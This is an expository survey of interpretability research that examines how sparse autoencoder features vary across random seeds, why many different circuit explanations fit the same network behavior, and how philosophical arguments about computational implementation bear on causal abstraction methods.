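An SAE's features also depend on the arbitrary random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the entries of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same entry in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

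SAEs with 32,768 entries on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries between runs, and SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and larger values of K reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Even with nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's entries appeared in no other run. Many of these had good descriptions, so a good description does not mean that an entry will reappear.

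Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this with 96 seeds. For each entry in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The figures below are for SAEs with 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2.

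| Design | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With about 60 active entries, the ReLU design is far more stable than TopK but reconstructs less well. When the two reconstruct about equally well, as in the second and fourth rows, ReLU is still more stable but needs almost three times as many active entries.

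Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable entries affected reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four unstable entries for every stable one to allow for the unstable ones being active less often. The descriptions of 39% of the unstable entries mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for the stable ones. The figure of 30% for Llama therefore probably understates how much the SAEs agree about the features that most affect reconstruction and prediction, although nobody has repeated the removal test on the Llama SAEs.

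The unstable entries are also less arbitrary as a group than individually, because they lie mostly in a limited set of dimensions that is similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but the entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the plane but represented it with different directions, just as a cross at any angle can reconstruct the circle. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable entry in a real model.

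In the main GPT-2 setting, more training reduced the unstable share until it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction is a poor guide to how far an SAE's entries have settled. One of their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed well after 5 million tokens, when only 2% of its entries closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

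They also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary as the amount of data grows. One condition is identifiability, which here means that every best solution has the same entries apart from their order. The circle violates this condition because all the rotated dictionaries are equally good, so no amount of data would make the SAEs agree on a concept of this kind.

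### Each design assumes a shape

The design of an SAE affects the shape of the region in which an entry can be active. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each design therefore carries an assumption about how the model arranges its concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. A TopK entry competes with other entries and can have a more complicated region, but the fixed K gives every concept the same number of active entries.

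For example, suppose that "cold", "warm" and "hot" lie in that order along one direction. A single flat boundary can isolate "cold" or "hot" but not "warm". Hindupur and colleagues tested a similar case with artificial clusters in two dimensions. They scored how well the best entry picked out a cluster, where 1 is perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than about 0.5 on a cluster that a straight line could not separate.

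In tests on five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation vector to a set of learned points and lets the number of active entries vary. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. Its entries also matched parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and object classes in an image model, better than those of the other SAEs. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one cluster into several. They present it as an example rather than the best design.

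They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all", which is too strong if it refers to the whole dictionary. Two ReLU entries can together identify "warm" if one is active for everything warmer than "cold" and the other only for "hot". "Warm" is then the region where the first is active and the second is not. The argument does hold for the usual practice of reading entries one at a time.

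### Concepts that lie on curves

The circle example matters because models seem to represent some concepts as curves rather than as separate directions. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* describes this work and reports that the circles causally affect what the models do.

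In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more cases in Llama 3.1 8B. They use "manifold" to mean a curve or curved surface with few dimensions. They wrote sets of sentences that varied mainly in one concept, such as temperature or color, and plotted the model's activations along the few directions in which those activations varied most. Activations for similar values lay close together along smooth shapes. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's output also changed gradually.

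The evidence for a true continuum is weaker for days than for temperatures or colors. The seven days give only seven clusters, and the circle through them is partly the observer's interpolation. The output should also change gradually along many paths, because the network is a mostly smooth function of its activations. The result is more informative for temperature, where the values between two points have their own meanings.

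An SAE could represent such a curve compactly, with a small group of entries that are active together and span the dimensions in which the curve lies, or it could tile the curve, with each entry covering one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama and found a mixture of the two. Reconstructing a curve took many more entries than it has dimensions, and the entries overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs had entries for the decade and entries for the last digit, which became active every ten years. For days of the week, the boundaries between entries followed angles in TopK SAEs and straight cuts in ReLU SAEs, matching the shapes Hindupur and colleagues had derived.

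*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar arrangement for counting. A language model predicting line breaks represented the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and individual features covered ranges of the count. Someone who listed these features separately could mistake them for unrelated detectors rather than parts of one counter.

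Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves also explain why different seeds produce different features, since a curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. This is plausible for the concepts they studied. But the unstable features in GPT-2 responded mostly to word fragments and punctuation, which do not obviously lie on curves, so tiling may not be the main cause of the instability there.

One remedy is to reassemble the pieces after training. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries using a statistical model of which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude one another, since both patterns can indicate that entries belong to the same curve. The method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions worked much less well. The researchers consider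 such reassembly unreliable and call for methods that look for curved shapes directly. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) proposes one.

### Two hidden states, infinitely many beliefs

Even a process with finitely many states can require a continuous description of the network that predicts it. Suppose that a machine has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it writes a 1 with probability 0.8 if it is in A and 0.2 if it is in B, and then it switches state with probability 0.1. A network that reads only the symbols cannot know which state the machine is in. The best it can do is to keep a belief p, the probability that the machine is in A. After a 1, Bayes' rule and the chance of a switch give the new belief

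p′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8p / (0.2 + 0.6p).

There is a similar rule for a 0. If the belief starts at 0.5, it develops as follows:

| Symbols read | Belief that the machine is in A |
|---|---|
| none | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 |
| 11 | 0.835 |
| 111 | 0.862 |
| 10 | 0.433 |
| 110 | 0.547 |

The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.2 + 0.6p, so any two different beliefs lead to different predictions and are therefore different causal states in Crutchfield and Young's sense. Each further 1 raises the belief by a smaller amount, and the belief never reaches its limit, so a perfect predictor of this two-state machine needs infinitely many states.

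An observer who knew about A and B might divide the beliefs at 0.5 into "probably A" and "probably B". That partition is not closed, because the beliefs after 1 and after 11 are both "probably A", but a 0 takes the first to 0.433 ("probably B") and the second to 0.547 ("probably A"). The number of states in the process that generated the data is therefore a poor guide to the number of states in a network that predicts it.

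Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers hold such beliefs in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers on the output of hidden-state processes and found that a linear map could recover the beliefs from the residual stream. For a process with three hidden states, the beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the same pattern appeared in the activations.

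A comparison with untrained networks is especially important here because some of the geometry could be present before training. In the two-state example, strings that share a long ending lead to nearly the same belief, and Kolen's random recurrent networks also placed such strings close together.

### Agreement between dictionaries

Despite the evidence that features depend on the observer's choices, there are also signs that dictionaries from different models agree. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds. They matched each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity on the same text was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. They conclude that features probably have some existence beyond a single model.

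Some agreement could come from the text rather than from anything the models learned, because both models process the same kind of data. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 and found that few features were stable across seeds, which makes the text less likely to be the full explanation, at least for GPT-2. Stability therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one even where description scores do not.

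Researchers have also tried to make SAEs from different training runs agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues describe several approaches, including archetypal SAEs, which tie dictionary entries to reference points derived from the data, and SAEs that learn their entries in a fixed order. Their own method pools entries from several runs, removes near-duplicates and starts a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had more stable features.

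This consistency is useful because it lets other researchers find and check the same feature, but it does not show that the features belong to the model. If a method tied the entries for the circle to fixed reference points, every run would produce the same angle, but the agreement would come from the reference points.

Another reply is to accept that there is no single correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard features as useful ways of "cutting up the activation space into categories" that can be divided further. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Several dictionaries could then all be accurate, just as a road atlas and a street plan can both be accurate at different scales.

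This position is reasonable, and finite machines offer a precedent, since the four-state and two-state automata for an even number of a's are both correct. But those two automata are compatible because each state of the four-state automaton falls entirely within one state of the two-state automaton.

Bricken and colleagues found that SAE features both split and merge as the dictionary grows, and Leask and colleagues found entries in larger dictionaries that smaller ones lacked altogether. Enlarging a dictionary is therefore more like going from q = 2 to q = 3, which moves the old boundary, than going from q = 2 to q = 4, which keeps it and adds new ones. In the one-unit network, going to q = 3 produced the false counter, and the network's outputs showed that the counter was wrong. To rule out a bad dictionary in the same way, a researcher has to connect its features to what the model does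 next.

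## How many circuits fit the same behavior

Unlike a list of features, a circuit explanation tries to show how a network gets from its input to its output. It names the parts of the network that produce one behavior and what each part computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to such an explanation. On the circuit-first route, a researcher finds a subnetwork that gives the same answers as the whole network, then works out what its parts compute. On the algorithm-first route, the researcher proposes an algorithm, then searches the activations for its variables, testing each candidate with interchange interventions.

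Méloux and colleagues asked whether either route leads to a single explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to check the candidates one by one.

### Counting explanations of XOR

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

For the circuit-first route, they ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 subnetworks got every test input right. They then looked for ways to read each of these as a set of logic gates. A reading assigns each neuron a gate and a boundary that divides its activations into 0 and 1. It is consistent if the gates, applied to these 0s and 1s, always agree with what the network computes. The 85 subnetworks averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

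The algorithm-first search covered just two candidate algorithms and every way of assigning their variables to groups of neurons. It found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, not counting any mapping contained in a larger one. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

### One circuit with 24 readings

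Méloux and colleagues also list every reading of a circuit in another XOR network of the same size. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer. In two of its readings, the neurons in the first hidden layer compute P, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and Q, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Those in the next layer compute R = "P implies Q", which is 0 only if P is 1 and Q is 0, and S = "P or Q".

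| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two readings differ only at the output neuron, which computes "not R" in one and "S and not R" in the other. Both formulas give XOR in every row. They would disagree only if R and S were both 0, which never happens. R is 0 only when P is 1, and S is then 1 as well. The two readings are still different accounts of the network, because the output depends on S in only one of them.

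An interchange intervention could distinguish "not R" from "S and not R". If we run the network on 01, where R is 0 and S is 1, but replace the S neuron's activation with its activation from a run on 11, where S is 0, "not R" predicts an output of 1 and "S and not R" predicts 0. At most one of them is right. The consistency test doesn't include this combination of R and S.

The circuit has 24 readings because there are six workable ways to place the boundaries and, for each, four ways to name the gates. The names differ only on combinations that normal inputs never produce, so interventions like this one would leave at most one set of names for each placement of the boundaries.

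Choosing the boundaries raises the same kind of problem as in automaton extraction. One first-layer neuron computes P if its boundary is near 0, but Q if the boundary is at 0.32. Its activation has three levels, depending on how many of the inputs are 1, and a two-valued variable has to merge the middle level with one of the others. A three-valued variable would avoid that choice. Much of the ambiguity in this circuit therefore comes from a weak test and from restricting variables to 0 and 1.

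The algorithm-first search, which does use interventions, was more selective in this network. Of 56 formulas for XOR that fit the network's depth, only four had a perfect mapping, and those four are closely related. They form two pairs. The formulas within each pair differ only in whether they use a statement or its opposite, and the longer pair adds a redundant check that at least one input is 1. The interventions therefore nearly determined the algorithm, at least among the formulas searched, but not its location, because either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is 1".

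### What makes the counts large

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. As width increased, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, so the networks' small size doesn't seem to explain the high counts. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

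The four-row truth table is a more likely cause, because a task with only four possible inputs leaves many combinations of internal values untested. A wider network also has more spare neurons that can do the same job. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three on several gates at once, the counts fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but not beyond that. This fits the idea that a network that must compute more functions has fewer alternative ways to compute them.

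They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s in the MNIST dataset. Its layers narrowed from 784 inputs to three neurons, followed by two more layers of three neurons and a single output. They searched only this final part and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its answers. Each of these circuits, combined with all the earlier layers, also reproduces the full network's answers. The result shows that many circuits can fit the same behavior even in a network trained on real images. It is weaker evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched is as small as the XOR network and still makes only a yes-or-no decision.

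### Whether one explanation is necessary

Méloux and colleagues do not require an explanation to be unique. One reply they consider is the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. They cite a dispute about distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find an algorithm's variables in a network. Makelov and colleagues objected that the method's interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and control.

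The pragmatic reply is sound for someone who only wants to predict outputs on ordinary inputs, since every reading of the XOR circuit predicts those. It is less helpful for control, because someone who plans to change the output by editing S needs to know whether the output depends on S, and the two readings differ on that.

Another reply is explanatory pluralism, the view in philosophy of science that a complex system can have several good explanations because they answer different questions or simplify it in different ways. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude these harmless cases by fixing both the behavior and the type of explanation. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. No experiment can distinguish those formulations, whereas one intervention can rule out at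 least one of the XOR readings. Pluralism is more convincing for explanations that still make the same predictions under every feasible intervention.

A third option is to prefer the simplest explanation, as researchers who extracted automata often did. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

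### How the test changes a circuit's score

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits in a language model, so researchers usually find one and report how well it performs. The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI), which Kevin Wang and colleagues found largely by hand. In this task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

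To test a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the model, overwriting its activations to remove the information in them. The replacements can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from a different prompt (resampling). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list five more choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to treat each position in the text separately. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

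The usual score for the IOI circuit uses the difference between the raw output scores for the right name and the wrong one. Dividing the circuit's difference by the full model's gives the share that the circuit recovers, which the original study reported as 87%. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable ways of measuring this share gave values above 100% or below 0%. The median was well over 100% when they ablated individual connections at specific text positions, the method they consider closest to the original hypothesis.

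A circuit's score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Adding up the preferences before dividing gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit behaves very differently from the model on many prompts.

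Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known algorithm, so its correct circuit should be known. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical value. Miller and colleagues conclude that a task has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. That choice can follow from what a researcher wants to know. Zero ablation tests what the model needs in order to work at all, and resampling tests what carries the information that varies between prompts.

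*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a small language model reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had practically no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions. They looked like a circuit for recalling capitals, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so the neurons supplied something the model needs but apparently nothing about a particular country.

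### Heads, neurons and thresholds

The size of the pieces also changes the result. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, using either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of pieces for each example and defined a task's circuit as the pieces kept in at least half of the examples.

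When circuits were built from whole components, the task circuit typically covered 89% of each example's circuit, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own (a difference of 0.7 percentage points). When circuits were built from neurons, a task's own circuit mattered much more than other tasks' circuits, but it covered only about 4% of each example's circuit. These figures come from one method for scoring the pieces. The circuits from a second method overlapped with these by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, where 1 means identical. Circuits for two different tasks from the same method overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method changed the component circuits more than the choice of task did.

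Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are the right unit and that most of them are understandable in modern models. If so, the observer would have one less choice to make, because finding the neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, but would still have to decide which neurons belong to a circuit. Yavuz tested this with questions that need two steps, such as naming the villain in the film whose hero is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons for their effect when given activations from a simpler question whose answer was Simba. Patching all 12 usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba, or the equivalent in other questions. This succeeded for 28 questions across three models, and for 17 of them, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. These groups are not complete circuits, because changing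 an answer is easier than producing the right one.

Automated searches for circuits also depend on a threshold. The method ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than the threshold. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that changing this threshold by a factor of 2.5 changed the size of the circuit two- to threefold. They also found that a common scoring practice inflates accuracy. When a search selects one of a component's outgoing connections, many studies test the circuit with all of them intact. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections.

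### Different connections, possibly the same mechanism

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that overlap as little as possible by penalizing each new search for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. For the IOI task, they found two subnetworks with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500. Each was 100% accurate with everything else set to zero, and they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in at least one of them. The penalty was not the main cause of the low overlap, since 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point had just 20 connections in common.

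Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many separate mechanisms for one task, but their results leave room for a less dramatic interpretation. When they removed the first of the two subnetworks from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 93% of the second subnetwork remained. Either the few shared connections are essential or the other remaining ones interfere. Some evidence supports the first possibility. A core of 11 connections from the intersection of many circuits was over 90% accurate by itself, and three of those reached 87%. With these three forbidden, the search found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole task. It did succeed when Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, so the core is not essential for either half.

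Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits do different things. Their models had to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare tokens in five models, three times for each condition, and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits for tokens of different frequency had different connections, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare tokens helped almost as much with common ones. The differences therefore don't show that the models handle rare words in a special way. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition returned noticeably different circuits.

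They call this "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy. When two connections can replace each other, the search must drop one, and small differences in the data determine which. As a check, they trained small transformers that did use separate parts for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

Some differences between circuits are real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on another. The two findings are compatible, since changing how rare the words are doesn't change the copying rule, while changing the form of a task may require a different method. In both studies, running each circuit on the other's inputs was informative, whereas comparing lists of connections would not have distinguished the two situations.

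*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for testing whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. The method makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to its parent's than to the other model's, allowing for a linear transformation. The score is 1 if the variant is equally close to both models and 0 if it is always closer to its parent.

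They tried this on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting model with a counting model averaged 0.01. On the IOI task, they compared models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Comparisons within a family averaged 0.73 for one family and 0.92 for the other, but comparisons between families averaged 0.13. That agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. The IOI result is less conclusive than the one for the hand-built models because the families were also trained differently, which could itself make their activations differ. The procedure also requires a circuit to be identified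 first, so its results are subject to any uncertainty about which components belong to that circuit.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how a language model handles a single prompt. The graphs use features instead of heads or neurons. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP block's output from its input using a small number of active features. The graph shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

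The graph includes an error node wherever the transcoders' predictions differ from the model's real activations. These nodes supply the difference, but the graph doesn't show what causes it. The graph is also built with fixed attention patterns, so it doesn't show why the attention heads attend to particular tokens. A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it by removing nodes and connections with little influence on the answer.

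Suppose a model prefers "Scar" to "Simba" by 5 units. The features in the pruned graph contribute 3 units, or 60% of the preference, error nodes contribute 1.4, and three pruned features contribute 0.2 each. Those three features contribute 0.6 units together, but pruning removes all of them because each one falls below a cutoff of 0.3. Pruning is therefore most likely to remove computation that the model spreads over many similar paths, which is also where several circuits are most likely to fit the same behavior.

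The errors can be large. In a 2024 forum comment, Bushnaq estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction typically made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is old and concerns autoencoders rather than transcoders, so it may not apply to current graphs. Bushnaq also pointed out that a circuit of features requires reconstructions at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further. Li and Subramani found that circuits of components or neurons were either consistent or specific to a task, but not both, and they report preliminary evidence that feature circuits don't solve this problem.

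### The retreat from complete accounts

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". These decisions are weak evidence about whether models have unique circuits. Lindsey's reasons are practical and include the need to investigate misbehavior in current models and the concern that their written reasoning reveals less of what they compute.

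The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, still works toward full explanations, but of very small models. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest model its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding the next one, which has 432 parameters, and failed. The XOR network of Méloux and colleagues is smaller than either, with 18 connections, and tens of thousands of explanations of it passed the usual tests. The results differ mostly because the standards differ, since an explanation that only has to match four rows of a truth table is far easier to find than a full understanding of the network.

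## When a mapping is too free to mean anything

Every explanation that Méloux and colleagues counted in their XOR networks relied on a translation from activations to an algorithm's variables, and their searches allowed only certain translations. Without such limits, a researcher can match a system to almost any computation. Philosophers of mind raised this problem about rocks and walls long before anyone looked for algorithms in language models.

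### Putnam's rock

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. He was arguing against functionalism, which in its computational form holds that a system has a mind because it runs the right kind of computation. If a rock runs every computation, functionalism implies that the rock has a mind. Chalmers sets out Putnam's construction and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

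The construction starts with automata that receive no input, so each state alone determines the next. Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. In the three minutes after noon, the rock passes through three sets of exact physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃, one for each minute. An observer can describe the rock as a machine that alternates between A and B by defining A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂", or as a machine that cycles through A, B and C by giving each set its own letter.

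| Minute | Physical states | Alternating machine | Three-state cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | r₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | r₃ | A | C |

The rock is bound to go through the right sequence in both cases, because the observer draws the partition to fit the run after it finishes. John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim in 1990, that under the right interpretation a wall runs the word processor WordStar.

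### Transitions that did not occur

Chalmers replies that Putnam's table matches only a trace, the sequence of states from a single run, whereas an automaton's definition also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If A leads to B, the system must move to B however it came to be in A. If the sun had come out at 12:01, the rock might have entered a physical state outside r₂, which the labels do not cover. They also leave out any state of the automaton that the run never reached.

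This requirement is easy to meet for automata without input. Chalmers shows that any system with a clock and a dial implements every such automaton. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and the dial stays in whatever position someone sets. An observer labels the clock's states with the automaton's successive states, then uses other dial positions for runs that start from states the first run missed. Every transition then holds, including those that never occur. Chalmers takes this as evidence that automata without input have too little structure to describe a mind.

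The requirement is harder to meet when the automaton takes inputs, because the same state must lead to different successors depending on the input. A clock fails because it advances the same way whatever the input. But a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. Each input history leaves the record in a different state, which the observer can label as the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs zero. With a record and a dial added, it also implements a machine that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

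The one-unit network from earlier sections is almost such a record, because its activation in binary lists the input symbols in reverse, except for any zeros at the start of the string. An observer can therefore match it to a four-state machine that accepts the same strings, those that end in 1, but also tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The observer reads the last symbol from the first binary digit and counts the 1s among all the digits. After 110 the activation is 0.011, which has an even number of 1s, and after another 1 it is 0.1011, which has an odd number.

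This match holds for every string and every next symbol. The partition is also closed and output-pure, the two conditions that guarantee a machine with the right outputs. But the network only stores the digits, and the observer's map does the counting. Noise would break the match, because activations with odd and even counts lie arbitrarily close together. By Casey's theorem, the states of a robust network must occupy regions with some width, which these macrostates lack.

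### States made of separate parts

To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires a system's state to have parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a separate physical region. The regions must affect one another as the automaton specifies, and this must hold for every combination of their values, including combinations that no normal run produces.

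A record of inputs is no longer enough, because each region would have to store the earlier contents of all the regions. With three components, the stored record triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, so no physical system could pass this way. Chalmers still regards the logical possibility as a flaw in the definition. One suggested repair would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but Chalmers does not work out what that would mean.

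Requiring each component to occupy a separate region may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move a variable from one place to another. But Chalmers shows that the components must be independent in some way. If each component can be an arbitrary function of the whole physical state, any system that implements an automaton with unstructured states also implements the corresponding automaton whose states have parts, so requiring parts adds no constraint.

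Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to counterfactuals and defends the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. His objection matters less for neural networks than for rocks, because a researcher can rerun a network with altered activations and observe transitions that did not occur in the original run. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, raises the separate problem that one system can implement several automata at once. Chalmers accepts this but maintains that whether a system implements a particular automaton is still an objective question.

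### Causal abstraction and the search for a rotation

Interpretability researchers have built the counterfactual requirement into a formal theory, which *Causal Abstraction* offers as a foundation for their field. The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable is computed from others. An intervention overrides a variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under a map τ if, for every allowed intervention i,

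τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i),

where ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) estimates how often the outputs agree when the interventions are swaps between inputs.

In the strictest version, constructive abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons, much like Chalmers's separate regions. But trained networks often mix variables in the same neurons. Suppose a network stores two facts, p and q, each 0 or 1, in two units as u = p + q and v = p − q. Copying u from another run can disturb both facts. But u + v = 2p and u − v = 2q, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each fact its own coordinate.

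Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. As Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, it rotates the activation vectors of the base and source inputs, copies chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, with the network and the algorithm fixed, so that the outputs match what the algorithm predicts.

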